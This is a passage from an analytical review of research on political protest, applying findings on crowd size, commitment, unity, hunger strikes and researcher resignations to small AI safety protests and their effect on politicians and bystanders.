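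In another version, only intense members of the minority make sacrifices, while the majority does nothing. Each sacrifice must be at least 1, because a mild voter would make any smaller sacrifice to be sure of the policy. This version works only if fewer than about 30 per cent of voters feel intensely. It is probably the closest version to AI safety protests, because supporters of rapid development rarely demonstrate.

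In Hill's theory, stronger feeling can make up for smaller numbers, but only up to a limit. In the worked example, a voter with an intensity of 10 would be certain to vote for the candidate who offered the policy, and caring more could not raise that probability. Even a voter who would die for the cause could therefore never outweigh more than ten mild ones. Hill's main model avoids this limit by assuming that nobody's vote is ever certain. Real campaigners can partly get round it by persuading others or giving money, but they still have only one vote each, however long they fast.

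The candidates in the model also know from the start how many voters are on each side, and they learn from a sacrifice only how much those voters care. An official watching a small AI protest may not know how many constituents agree with it, and Hill's theory offers no way to infer that number from how much the protesters suffered.

The problem is worse in a large electorate, where no single person's sacrifice is likely to change the outcome, so even intense voters are tempted to leave it to others. Hill handles this by assuming that candidates consider a group intense only if every member makes the sacrifice. Taken literally, that would undermine small protests. If 5,000 people in a city favoured a freeze on AI and only 24 of them fasted, candidates would conclude that the group didn't care very much. Hill mentions Lohmann's model as an alternative in which one person's action can matter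 if citizens' private information tends to agree.

### From three fasters to 3,000 supporters

A sympathetic observer might reason the other way, and treat the few who make a sacrifice as the visible part of a much larger group. This takes an assumption about how rare such people are among those who care. If a fraction *p* of strongly concerned people would fast, and *k* people are fasting, the estimated number of strongly concerned people is

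*k* / *p*

If one in 1,000 strongly concerned people would fast, three fasters imply about 3,000 such people. Even if that rate were exactly right, the estimate could be far off by chance. If the number of fasters follows a Poisson distribution, three would be unsurprising with anywhere from roughly 600 to 8,800 strongly concerned people.

But nobody knows what share of strongly concerned people would fast, and any estimate of their number depends entirely on that share. Three fasters imply 300 such people if one in 100 would fast, and 30,000 if one in 10,000 would. The fast doesn't show which estimate is right, or how many people are mildly concerned, since none of them would fast.

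The estimate also fails if people fast for reasons that have little to do with how widely others share their concern. They might have fasted for other causes, have unusually few obligations or be drawn to extreme acts. Suppose that a country has on average three people who would fast over AI even if nobody else was strongly concerned, much like the extremists whom Lohmann's leader subtracts from a crowd. An official should then expect three fasters even if there are no hidden supporters. If there were also 3,000 hidden supporters who fasted at a rate of one in 1,000, the official should expect six. An official who began with even odds on these two possibilities should, after seeing three fasters, put the probability that the 3,000 exist at about 28 per cent.

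Friendship among protesters can also inflate the estimate. If three housemates decide together to go on hunger strike, their choice is closer to one independent decision than to three.

Organisations can sometimes measure a ratio of this kind for less extreme commitments. *One year of PauseAI UK*, an account of the British branch of a campaign to pause advanced AI development, reports that about 20 volunteers spend more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 people will fairly reliably come to events when asked. Future Humanism reports that about 500 people joined the February 2026 march that the branch's director helped to organise. Very roughly, each level of involvement had a fifth as many people as the next easier one.

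Someone who knew these ratios and met the 20 volunteers could make a decent guess at the size of the march. Estimating the number of worried people in Britain from the size of the march would be much harder, because most of them have probably never been asked to do anything. And a ratio for three hours of administration isn't useful for estimating how many people would refuse food.

### When a sacrifice may also reveal knowledge

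A stranger's fast shows that they are sincere but not that they are right, because someone with no access to an AI company's research would usually have fasted either way. When an employee who has seen that research resigns, it can also be evidence that they are right. If researchers are three times as likely to resign in protest when the internal results are alarming as when they aren't, an observer who starts at even odds should become 75 per cent confident that the results are alarming after learning that one randomly chosen researcher has resigned in protest.

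Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is a well-documented example. According to 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese article about New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of AI companies, Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher whose job was to make models more capable and autonomous. He had worked at OpenAI from 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026. The job at first felt like any other mathematical research, but by the end the abilities he expected in the next models frightened him.

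Coxon wrote on X that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before any of his equity would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Some people suspect that AI researchers who warn of catastrophe have a financial motive, since someone who owns part of an AI company might profit from the idea that its products are powerful enough to end the world. Coxon left before he owned any shares, which gave observers a good reason to reject that motive in his case. A week-long fast would have been more painful, but it would not have answered the suspicion if he had owned shares.

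Giving up the equity doesn't rule out other motives. Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the time Axios interviewed him, and a person could want that attention. A researcher with experience at two leading companies can probably also find other well-paid work, so his loss may have been smaller than it looks.

Coxon's knowledge supports some of his claims better than others. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are caught in a race. He had worked among both groups, and few outsiders could check this claim. He was also well placed to know what the next models were expected to do. Years inside a laboratory give a researcher less of an advantage in predicting whether such models could end humanity, because nobody has observed such an event.

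Most of Coxon's colleagues stayed, even though they may have seen similar evidence. This is only a weak sign that they disagreed, because they were being paid to stay. 虎嗅网 also notes that companies may let departing employees keep their vested shares only if they promise not to disparage the company, so some who left for the same reasons could be keeping quiet. And by Coxon's account, people at Anthropic stay partly because they think a less responsible company would otherwise build powerful AI first, so they could be as frightened as Coxon and still stay.

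Further resignations add more evidence if the people resigning saw different things. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports the departure of David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and argued in The Atlantic that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Robinson's job presumably taught him more about how OpenAI handles and discloses risk than about how capable its next model would be. His departure is therefore stronger evidence for Coxon's complaint about how companies behave than for Coxon's fear of the next models.

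### Must well-resourced protesters give up more?

If Gause is right, it matters whether AI safety protesters are closer to the poor group or the rich one. The evidence is patchy, and much of it concerns leaders. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work at a think tank, according to Fortune (April 2026). Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, is a doctoral student at Oxford who studies the inner workings of AI models. A volunteer quoted in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* works in IT automation. The volunteer had never done advocacy before and felt unsuited to it.

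Others have less money or less security. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that the 13 protesters whom police removed from OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026, after a two-hour occupation, were students. PauseAI US's supporters also include members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and artists who fear losing their work. Labour unions helped found Irreplaceable. These examples don't show what the typical protester earns, but a legislator who has met only the leaders would probably put the movement in the well-resourced group.

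Hill, citing Gause, accepts that well-resourced people have to do more to show the same intensity. A $1,000 donation is a sacrifice for someone living paycheck to paycheck but not for a billionaire. Likewise, a programmer who can make up the hours in the evening gives up less by attending a weekday protest than a warehouse worker who loses a shift's pay.

Money doesn't make every sacrifice easier, however. An arrest may endanger a professional licence or a visa, so a doctor or a foreign doctoral student could have more to lose than someone with neither. Hunger is also much the same for rich and poor, although savings make it easier to take weeks off work and pay for medical care. A well-resourced protester may therefore be more believable if they choose a hardship that money can't ease than if they spend more money. This could partly explain why hunger strikes appeal to a movement whose best-known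 members are graduates, though a legislator would still have to notice the difference between such a hardship and spending.

Education can also help protesters in a way that Gause's theory leaves out. Miller gives up little by attending a march, so his presence is modest evidence of how much he cares. But he studies how AI models work, so his presence is better evidence than most people's that the worry has some technical basis. His attendance should therefore matter more to a legislator who wants to know whether AI is dangerous than to one who wants to know whether voters are angry about it.

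Even a severe sacrifice by well-resourced protesters doesn't fully meet an angry-voter test, because it doesn't show how many voters share their concern. The low-income and minority protesters in Gause's data belonged to groups whose numbers in a district a legislator could look up in the census. From their protest, the legislator could learn that an issue might decide how a known bloc of constituents voted. People worried about AI aren't concentrated in particular neighbourhoods or counted as a category in the census, so a legislator who is fully convinced that three fasters are sincere still has to find out from another source whether they speak for 300 constituents or 30,000.

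## What do politicians respond to when protest size and commitment vary?

Voting records like those Gause used can't show how a legislator would have reacted to the same protest with ten times as many people, because large and small protests usually differ in other ways too. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a protest, changing its features one by one and asking politicians how they would react. Two Belgian experiments, neither about AI, varied the size of the crowd in this way, and one also varied the protesters' commitment.

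### An asylum march in 32 versions

Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested Tilly's four qualities on 269 elected politicians, among them 251 members of Belgium's national and regional parliaments and 12 ministers. Interviewers visited the politicians in their offices in spring 2015 and showed each of them two invented television news reports, each about a minute long. In both, demonstrators in Brussels called for a quicker, clearer and more humane asylum procedure. The researchers made 32 versions of the report by giving each of five features a low and a high form. Four of the features were Tilly's:

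| Quality | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Broken shop windows, scuffles and arrests | A calm march without incidents |
| Unity | Some want a clearer asylum policy, others want peace in Syria | Everyone has the same demand |
| Numbers | About 500 people, far fewer than expected | More than 5,000 people, far more than expected |
| Commitment | No further protest planned | The second march in ten days, with another planned for the next week |

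The fifth feature, the diversity of the marchers, made no significant difference.

After each report, the politicians answered six questions on scales from 0 to 10, which the researchers averaged in pairs. Salience combined how far the marchers had caught the politician's interest with how likely the politician was to mention the march to colleagues. Position combined sympathy and agreement. Intended action combined taking a public stance with taking a formal step, such as asking a question in parliament. The table shows how many points the high version of each quality added, with an asterisk where the effect was significant at the 5 per cent level:

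| Quality | Salience | Position | Intended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.35* | 0.28* | 0.44* |
| Unity | 0.28* | 0.35* | 0.35* |
| Worthiness | 0.03 | 0.38* | 0.12 |
| Commitment | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

These effects are small compared with the differences between politicians. A march high in all four qualities scored 6.4 for position on average, compared with 5.3 for a march low in all four. But in the researchers' model, salience scores differed by more than six points between the politicians whose party, region, speciality and earlier opinions most favoured asylum seekers and those at the other extreme. Numbers and unity seemed to work equally well on both kinds of politician.

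Many of the marchers were undocumented migrants, who could not vote in Belgian elections, so politicians who cared about the size of the march can't have been thinking only of the marchers' votes. They may have taken the crowd as a sign that many Belgians agreed with the marchers, or that there was a problem they would soon have to deal with.

### Did commitment make up for numbers?

The 0.18-point effect of commitment on salience just missed statistical significance (p = .063). When Wouters and Walgrave analysed the two parts of the salience measure separately, commitment made politicians more likely to mention the march to colleagues (p = .014) but did not clearly raise their own interest in it (p = .397). This result is modest because one positive finding among several outcomes could be due to chance.

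Commitment may still matter. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its effect on salience runs from about −0.01 to 0.37, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the estimated effect of numbers.

The experiment allows a rough comparison between a small, committed march and a large, uncommitted one. Each politician watched two reports that were exact opposites, so about half the politicians saw this pair. The published estimates imply that the large, uncommitted march scored higher by 0.16 points on salience, 0.17 on position and 0.28 on intended action. Commitment therefore offset about half of the effect of smaller numbers on salience, and a bit more than a third on the other two measures. But the margins of error are around 0.3 points, so none of these gaps is clearly different from zero.

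Substitution could also take a stronger form, in which commitment matters more when few people come. A politician might be struck by the persistence of 500 marchers but hardly notice it in a crowd of 5,000. Tilly's product, taken literally, implies the reverse, because the same increase in commitment adds more to the score when the crowd is larger. A test of the interaction between numbers and commitment could detect either pattern, but the article reports no such test. Its 48 interaction tests, none of them significant, each pair a feature of the march with a characteristic of the politician.

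Such a test would probably have found nothing anyway. Each politician saw marches that differed in both size and commitment, so nobody saw the same small march with and without commitment. To find out whether commitment mattered more in small marches, the researchers would have had to compare different politicians, whose opinions on asylum varied greatly. The variances they report imply that an interaction would have needed to be nearly one point on the salience scale to reach significance, almost three times the effect of numbers.

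Commitment also had a narrow meaning in this experiment. In the high version, the marchers came back repeatedly, and the pictures showed one chanting through a megaphone and another shaking a clenched fist. In the low version, a participant stood around smoking and drinking. Nobody fasted, lost a job or accepted arrest for the cause. The only people arrested were troublemakers in the low-worthiness version, which also had broken windows and made politicians less sympathetic. So the experiment can't show how politicians would react to a hunger strike.

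Persistence is the easier kind of commitment for a small AI safety group to show, since two dozen people can protest every week. On this evidence, persistence might get the group talked about in a legislator's office.

The treatment of numbers has a different problem, because it varied both turnout and how turnout compared with expectations. The report described the smaller march as a disappointment with 500 people and the larger one as a surprise success with 5,000. Politicians may have responded to the headcount, the comparison with expectations, or both. Separating them would require a version in which 500 people exceeded expectations and another in which 5,000 fell short. The distinction matters a lot for AI safety protests because organisers can't easily turn 24 people into 5,000, but they have some control over what officials and reporters expect.

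### Ten people or 500

Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians' Engagement with Protests*, tested protests as small as a typical AI safety protest. In spring 2023, 1,003 local politicians in Flanders and Brussels, most of them municipal councillors, each read a few sentences about an imaginary protest in their own municipality against the shortage of affordable housing. Either ten or 500 people took part. They chanted peacefully in the street, or some of them squatted in an abandoned house and disturbed the neighbours. They asked the politician either to convert an empty office building into affordable housing or, more vaguely, to resolve the housing crisis. The text gave no expected turnout and didn't mention commitment.

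The politicians then rated how likely they were to react in each of six ways, on a scale from 1 to 7. They could combine reactions, for instance by meeting the protesters and also asking for police. An asterisk again marks significance at the 5 per cent level:

| Reaction | Effect of 500 people instead of ten | Effect of peaceful chanting instead of squatting |
|---|---|---|
| Listen to the demands | 0.06 | 0.38* |
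| Propose a meeting | 0.04 | 0.20* |
| Raise the issue within the party | 0.20* | 0.23* |
| Not respond | −0.18* | 0.05 |
| Want police to secure the site | 0.44* | −0.96* |
| Want disruptive protesters arrested | 0.27* | −0.68* |

A crowd fifty times as large made politicians barely more willing to listen to the protesters or meet them. It made them more likely to raise housing with party colleagues and less likely to ignore the protest, but size had its largest effect on whether they wanted police. Leuschner suggests that a bigger crowd makes an issue seem urgent without making the protesters easier to talk to. Peaceful conduct made politicians more willing to listen, meet the protesters and raise housing with colleagues.

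Politicians were surprisingly willing to listen to ten protesters. Even when some of the protesters were squatting and their demand was vague, the estimated willingness to listen was about 5.3 out of 7. Politicians know they are supposed to listen to citizens, so their answers probably overstate their willingness somewhat. But if they had regarded ten people as a handful of malcontents, they could easily have shown it by choosing not to respond, and few did.

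Leuschner expected politicians to favour protests they thought included their own voters, and asked them to guess what share of the protesters voted for their party. The average guess was 29 per cent. Peaceful conduct raised the average by eight percentage points, while a crowd of 500 raised it by about two, which was not significant at the 5 per cent level.

If roughly 29 per cent of protesters are the politician's voters, however, a protest of ten would include about three of them and a protest of 500 about 145. A politician who was counting votes should have been much keener to listen to the larger protest. Politicians were almost equally willing to listen to both, which suggests that their willingness depends less on the number of votes than on whether the protesters seem reasonable.

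The effect of protest size also varied with politicians' ideology. A crowd of 500 raised willingness to listen by almost half a point among politicians at the far left of the left-right scale. The effect shrank towards the right and disappeared a little right of centre. Housing is traditionally a left-wing issue in Belgium, so left-wing politicians may have seen a large housing protest as a gathering of their own side.

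A second experiment had similar results. Leuschner (2024), in *Asymmetric Responsiveness*, presented 1,124 Swedish local politicians with protests about school budgets, varying who the protesters were and what they wanted but not how many came. Politicians on both sides responded more to protesters whose policy preferences they shared, and the left was more responsive overall. Those who thought protests were of no use in political decisions, mostly members of the right-wing Moderate Party, responded least. An official with that view may dismiss two dozen people outside an AI company for reasons that have little to do with the size of the crowd.

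### Why size mattered more in one experiment

The two Belgian studies mostly measured different outcomes, so their findings about numbers conflict less than they seem to. A politician can listen to 500 people as easily as to ten, but meeting 500 is impractical, which may have cancelled out any greater wish to meet them. The most similar outcomes are raising the issue within the party, in the housing study, and mentioning the march to colleagues or taking formal action, in the asylum study. Size increased the first, as well as the combined scores that include the other two.

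Some of the remaining disagreement could be chance. In the asylum study, the effect of protest size on salience was 3.5 per cent of the scale's length. In the housing study, the effect of size was 3.3 per cent on raising the issue within the party and 1 per cent on listening. But the confidence interval for listening reaches about 3.3 per cent, so the true effect on listening could be nearly as large as the asylum study's effect on salience.

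The level of government probably also matters. Ten protesters in a town of 20,000 are one resident in 2,000, and a councillor may know some of them. In a US congressional district of about 760,000 people, the same proportion would be about 380 protesters. A member of Congress might therefore treat two dozen people with less courtesy than a Flemish councillor would, although neither study tested this.

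The studies also cover different ranges, so a crowd of 500 was the mass protest in the housing study but the failure in the asylum study. AI safety protests tend to be near the bottom of the lower range. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people on 17 September, the final day of a large technology conference. Neither experiment compares a crowd that small with one of 5,000. The hundreds who marched in July would have been a big crowd by the housing study's standards and perhaps a poor one by the asylum study's.

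Expectations may also explain part of the difference. A tenfold increase in size affected every outcome when the news report also said that turnout had beaten expectations, while a fiftyfold increase with no mention of expectations affected only some of them. This pattern is consistent with surprise having a large effect, but the other differences between the studies could also have produced it.

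Some evidence from real protests fits this reading. In *Friday on My Mind*, Butcher and Pinckney (2022) studied government concessions outside the West. People may join protests because they can tell the government is about to give in, so the study used an instrumental variable, something that changes crowd size without otherwise affecting what the government does. It found that larger protests were less likely to win concessions. Butcher and Pinckney suggest that governments respond to protests they did not anticipate, because only those reveal something new about how stable the regime is. Democratic legislators worry about re-election rather than revolution, so the finding may not apply in San Francisco or Washington.

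Research on real protests has concentrated on big ones. Wouters (2025), in *Protest, Public opinion and Electoral preferences*, a proposal for a five-year project, complains that researchers studying protest's effect on public opinion tend to pick a single impressive mobilisation because they already suspect it had an effect. Conclusions from such cases are a poor guide to what a few dozen people can do. Wouters expects politicians to react supportively to exceptionally large protests, especially when a grassroots group unexpectedly brings out a mass of people, because politicians will assume that unorganised citizens are close to the typical voter. Wouters also expects politicians to respond to disruptive protests by attacking the protesters' legitimacy.

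The effect of protest may also depend on what the public already thinks. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters, in *The Public, the Protester, and the Bill*, expected protest to have no direct effect on how much attention legislatures give an issue, but to amplify the public's existing priorities. If so, whether two dozen protesters get a hearing could depend on whether voters are already anxious about AI.

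Wouters and Walgrave asked other researchers to repeat their asylum experiment with different issues, countries and versions of the four qualities, but no one seems to have directly replicated it as of late 2026. The housing study comes close to replicating the tests of size and peaceful conduct, but it leaves out commitment. The evidence on how politicians weigh commitment against numbers therefore still comes largely from one experiment on one issue.

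### One demand or many

Unity had about as much effect as numbers in the asylum experiment. On all three measures, a march of 500 people with a single demand scored within a tenth of a point of a march of 5,000 people with scattered demands. For a group that can't attract thousands, unity is a more promising substitute for numbers than commitment is, and much less painful.

When some marchers raised a second topic, politicians became less supportive of the first. Wouters and Walgrave offer two explanations. A single message is easier to understand and act on, and it suggests an organised group that could campaign against a politician or strike a bargain. Disagreement with the second demand can't explain the result, because those marchers were asking for peace in Syria, which hardly any Belgian politician opposed.

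Real protests show a similar pattern. In *Loud and Clear*, Fassiotto and Soule (2017) studied how American women's protests between 1961 and 1995 affected attention in Congress. They found that the strength and clarity of a protest's signal both mattered. Protests with a focused message were more likely to have an effect than those without one.

Mueller (2022), in *Crowd Cohesion and Protest Outcomes*, used software to measure how similar participants' stated reasons for attending were at 97 protests in Europe and Latin America. Where the reasons were more alike, protesters were more likely to win concessions within three years, after adjustment for other differences. Mueller contrasts two British campaigns. Take Back Parliament wanted a more proportional voting system and got a referendum on electoral reform, but not the system it wanted. Occupy London called for income redistribution, clean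 energy, health services and much else, and some members of Parliament said they couldn't work out what the protesters wanted.

Campaigns with one demand may also succeed because they ask for less or have more experienced organisers. The asylum experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the versions at random. Its results also favour unity, so the case for unity is fairly strong.

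A demand can be focused without being detailed. In the housing study, politicians were no more responsive to a request to convert an empty office building than to a request to resolve the housing crisis. If anything, they were slightly less willing to listen to the specific request, and Leuschner suggests they may have felt they already understood it. Both requests had a single topic, so this doesn't contradict the evidence for unity. The finding suggests that "freeze AI" might work as well on a politician as a detailed treaty proposal, if everyone at the protest asks for it.

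By this standard, the July 2026 march had an advantage besides its size, because it made a single conditional demand of the heads of the AI laboratories. The October rally's official message was also fairly narrow, but signs about water and data centres added a second topic, much as the banners about Syria did in the low-unity report.

The march in San Francisco on 14 November 2026 had a long list of demands. The research suggests that this weakened its message, though how much depends on how the demands fitted together. If each was a step towards slowing AI development, an official could still have summed up the march in a sentence. If the list combined a freeze with unrelated grievances, the march was closer to Occupy London. A long list still differs somewhat from the disunity in the asylum experiment, where the marchers all seemed to have their own reasons, because people who agree on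 a list of demands have shown some unity.

Organisers often have good reason to list many demands, since each may bring in another group of supporters. The asylum results give a rough idea of how many extra people would justify a longer list. If every tenfold increase in a crowd adds as much as the increase from 500 to 5,000 did, and reported expectations played no part, doubling a crowd from 24 to 48 would add about 0.1 points to salience. Losing unity would take away 0.28. The crowd would have to grow more than sixfold, to around 150, to make up for that loss in salience. For politicians' agreement with the protesters, it would have to grow about eighteenfold, to around 430. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has tested the tenfold assumption on crowds this small, but an extra demand that brings in a dozen people seems likely to do more harm than good if politicians are the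 audience.

Mueller proposes a compromise in which a coalition takes up its demands one at a time, so that each protest has a single theme. Small AI groups protest often enough to do this, but persistence is easiest to see when the demand stays the same. An official who hears about data centres in September, a freeze in October and jobs in November may not realise that the same people protested each time.

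## How do bystanders judge small, committed protests?

Wouters and Walgrave showed Belgian politicians an asylum march, and the politicians responded most consistently to its numbers and unity. Ordinary people seem to care less about the size of the crowd and more about who is in it and how they behave, which is good for small protests.

### What viewers respond to

*The Persuasive Power of Protest* (Wouters, 2019) reports two experiments with invented television news items. The first showed Belgian citizens a demonstration by asylum seekers, and the second showed Americans a Black Lives Matter protest against police brutality. *Getting Public Opinion on their Side?*, Wouters's earlier summary of the same work, describes the Belgian sample as representative.

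Wouters expected viewers to favour protests that displayed Tilly's four qualities and diversity, meaning a mix of young and old, rich and poor, employers and employees. In both countries, viewers gave more support to protesters who were diverse, well behaved and united. Numbers and commitment may also have had some effect, but they apparently didn't win people over as reliably as good behaviour did.

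Wouters's explanation is that people support protesters they can identify with, and identification accounted for part of the effect in the American experiment. Levine, in *the value of diversity and discussion within social movements*, quotes Wouters's argument that a diverse crowd gives more viewers someone to identify with and makes the grievance seem to concern everyone. White Americans viewed Black Lives Matter protests more favorably when some participants were white, while black viewers' opinions stayed the same. Diversity seems to help most with people who would otherwise see nobody like themselves in the crowd.

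Even a protest of two dozen people can be diverse. Passers-by might see 24 programmers picketing an AI company as a quarrel within the industry, but the protest would be harder to dismiss that way if the group included a nurse, a priest and a few pensioners. Diversity made no significant difference to the Belgian politicians, so organisers may gain more from a varied crowd when the public is watching than when officials are.

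Viewers' existing opinions also strongly affected how they judged the protesters in both countries. A well-composed crowd can therefore improve its reception somewhat, but many viewers will have partly formed their judgment before they see it.

### Who would join?

Bystanders can approve of a protest without wanting to join it. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* (Bailey, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined what makes people willing to join. Its three online experiments used a new 12-item questionnaire, WUNC-12, to measure how people rate a movement on Tilly's four qualities (worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment). People who rated a movement higher also tended to consider it more legitimate and more effective. Movements that focused on a single issue and had demographically varied members received higher ratings, which helped to explain why people were more willing to join them.

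It is harder to tell whether the ratings caused the willingness to join, because the researchers could choose what participants learned about a movement but not what impressions they formed of it. Someone who already likes a movement may rate it as worthy, united and committed partly because they like it.

Bailey and colleagues' main finding doesn't settle whether commitment attracts recruits to a group that seems small, because it concerns perceptions of the four qualities taken together. If everyone who rated a group two points higher on commitment also rated it two points higher on numbers, nobody could tell from the ratings which of the two made people want to join. To separate them, researchers would have to vary the group's size and commitment independently.

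Keeping to a single issue may matter less to potential recruits than to politicians. *United We Stand, Divided We Fall?* asked Americans who identify as Democrats about hypothetical organisations founded to elect Democratic candidates. They were more willing to join and donate to cohesive organisations, but they accepted members with different goals as long as those members didn't actively disagree. By that standard, the signs about water and about unelected companies at the October rally in San Francisco would have put off few recruits, since a person can easily hold both views.

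Survey answers are an imperfect guide to what people will do. *Do Words Matter* (2026), a study of climate activism, notes that intentions correlate at best modestly with behaviour, so it measures real donations instead. The gap between intention and action is probably wide for protests, because joining one means giving up an afternoon and perhaps explaining it to an employer.

*A novel momentum-based intervention sustains real-life participation in a social movement* measured real participation in protests against a legal reform. The successful intervention was a message that the protests had grown and gained the momentum they needed. A small group can show growth more easily than size. An AI safety group that went from 12 people to 24 could truthfully tell supporters that it had doubled, but a message that keeps people coming to a mass movement may not work for such a small group.

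### Why people believe those who act on their beliefs

The theory most favorable to small protests comes from research on how beliefs spread. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people would be easy to exploit if they believed everything they heard, so they look for what he called credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions that anyone who didn't hold the belief would have good reason to avoid. Someone who says a wild mushroom is safe becomes more convincing after eating one.

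Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on a campaign to promote home solar panels in 58 American towns with a total of 1.4 million residents. Each town had community organisers who encouraged their neighbours to sign up. Organisers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than those who hadn't.

Organisers who bought panels may have been keener or better at persuading people. To rule this out, the researchers ran three survey experiments that randomly assigned 1,805 people to read about an organiser who either had or had not installed panels. The organiser with panels was again more persuasive, because participants thought this organiser had more faith in them.

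Kraft-Todd and colleagues focused on behaviour that is rare or unpopular, where an advocate can't point out that everyone else is doing it. AI safety groups are often in the same position. If the theory holds for protest, bystanders could learn something from one person's actions even when there is no crowd.

But a solar organiser does what they are asking others to do, and gets lower electricity bills in return, whereas a hunger striker doesn't want bystanders to stop eating. Fasting is also equally unpleasant whether or not AI is dangerous, while eating the mushroom is a bad idea if it is poisonous. Henrich counted martyrdom as a credibility-enhancing display, so the theory extends to people who suffer for a belief, but the solar results don't show how well it works in such cases.

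Some acts by AI safety campaigners resemble the solar case more closely. Jacob Coxon said that AI companies were racing recklessly and then stopped working for one. A campaigner who asks the public to cancel chatbot subscriptions should be more believable after cancelling their own, and would lose little by doing so. If Henrich is right, a modest act that matches the message could persuade more people than a painful act that doesn't.

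Experiments on scientists who protest are a little closer to the case of AI protests. *Out of the labs and into the streets* cites Friedman's finding that people thought climate risks were greater when a scientist engaged in civil disobedience. Its own experiment compared scientists who only endorsed a climate protest with scientists who took part. The hypothesis was that taking part would win more support for the activists and their policies. Bystanders might credit a machine-learning researcher who risked arrest at an AI protest, like Coxon, with knowledge as well as sincerity.

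### When other people pay

Most experiments on confrontational protest test disruption rather than sacrifice. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on what they called extreme protest actions, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. The causes ranged from animal rights to opposition to abortion. These tactics reduced support for the movements, because people thought the actions immoral and identified less with the activists. In five of the six experiments, support for the cause itself also fell.

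*Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025) found that readers thought worse of climate protesters' actions when the protesters blocked a street, but didn't become significantly less supportive of their demands. In June 2023, people in Germany read one of three versions of an invented newspaper report about a climate protest near the Ministry of Transport in Berlin. The protesters either demonstrated in a park beside the ministry, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and met with force from a driver.

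The readers were an unusually friendly audience. Joly and colleagues recruited them through social media and their own mailing list, and two thirds were men. They rated the protest in the park 8.0 on average, on a scale from 1 to 11. People who already want stronger climate policy may be able to dislike a blockade without changing their minds about the climate.

The experiment could also have missed a small effect. Joly and colleagues aimed for about 1,550 usable responses, or roughly 500 in each group. If support for the demands had a standard deviation of three points, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be almost 0.4 points, so the experiment would probably not have detected a quarter-point drop in support caused by a blockade.

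Surveys around real protests also found no backlash against the protesters' goal. *Protest movements* describes three surveys, each with a new sample, taken at different times around disruptive climate protests in Britain. Support for climate policies didn't fall. The researchers gave this evidence their lowest rating, and Wouters points out that such comparisons usually assume people noticed the protest. That assumption is doubtful even for a road blockade in the national news, and much more doubtful for a few dozen people outside an office.

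It isn't clear whether AI protests would get the response that Feinberg and colleagues found or the one that Joly and colleagues found. Most people have had longer to form an opinion about climate change than about a freeze on AI, so their views on AI may be easier to change in either direction. A group that chains shut OpenAI's front doors mostly inconveniences the company it is protesting against. Bystanders may forgive that more readily than a traffic jam, because it doesn't delay people they identify with.

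### The few tests of suffering

The third version of the Berlin report describes a similar blockade that also burdened drivers, but in this one a protester was hurt or manhandled for taking part. Joly and colleagues expected the attack to win back some of the sympathy that the blockade had lost, as attacks on civil rights marchers had done in the 1960s, but it made no significant difference. Suffering may gain protesters little sympathy when bystanders already blame them for causing trouble for others.

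Hunger strikes separate sacrifice from disruption more cleanly. Joly and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on nonviolent tactics by Arves, Gallagher Cunningham and McCulloch (2019), Huff and Kruszewska (2016), and Gonzatti, Hunger and Hutter (2023). The table shows who mainly bore the burden in each case:

| Experiment | Tactic | Compared with | Burden mainly on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
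| Arves and colleagues | Hunger strike | No information about tactics | Protesters | More favourable opinion of the group |
| Arves and colleagues | Demonstration | No information about tactics | Protesters, slightly | More favourable opinion of the group |
| Arves and colleagues | Blockade or sit-in | No information about tactics | Others | No significant effect |
| Huff and Kruszewska | Occupation | Demonstration | Others | No significant effect on support for negotiating with the group |
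| Gonzatti and colleagues | Street blockade or damage to art | Peaceful demonstration | Others | Less support, and less perceived legitimacy |

In Arves and colleagues' experiment, hunger strikes and ordinary demonstrations improved people's opinions of rebel groups, but blockades didn't. These results are consistent with bystanders respecting sacrifice and resenting disruption, but the hunger strikes may have helped because they were peaceful. Demonstrations also improved opinions, though they demand far less of the people taking part. People who know only that a group is a rebel group may well assume it is violent, so news of any peaceful tactic should improve their opinion of it.

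A small AI safety group would gain less from that kind of reassurance, since few bystanders would expect it to plant a bomb. To find out whether the hardship itself helps, an experiment would need to compare a hunger strike with a peaceful vigil by the same number of people making the same demand.

### Which bystanders would a sacrifice move?

Sacrifice can convince bystanders that protesters are sincere, but how much it changes their view depends on how much they doubted it before. Suppose that sincere believers are five times as likely to go on hunger strike as people who only want attention. A bystander who thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a protester was sincere should raise that to 77 per cent after hearing of a strike, while one who started at 90 per cent should rise only to 98 per cent. Someone who suspects that warnings about AI are insincere therefore learns more from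 a hunger strike than someone who has always thought the protesters sincere but misguided.

A severe sacrifice could also make protesters harder to identify with. Most people can imagine giving up an afternoon to hold a sign, but few can imagine refusing food for weeks over AI. If bystanders support people who resemble them, as Wouters argues, a hunger strike might make a protester more believable but less relatable. The net effect may depend on who is watching. Protesters can probably limit the loss of relatability by being recognisably ordinary in other ways. Bystanders might identify more with a working parent who fasts for a few days than with a full-time activist who does the same.

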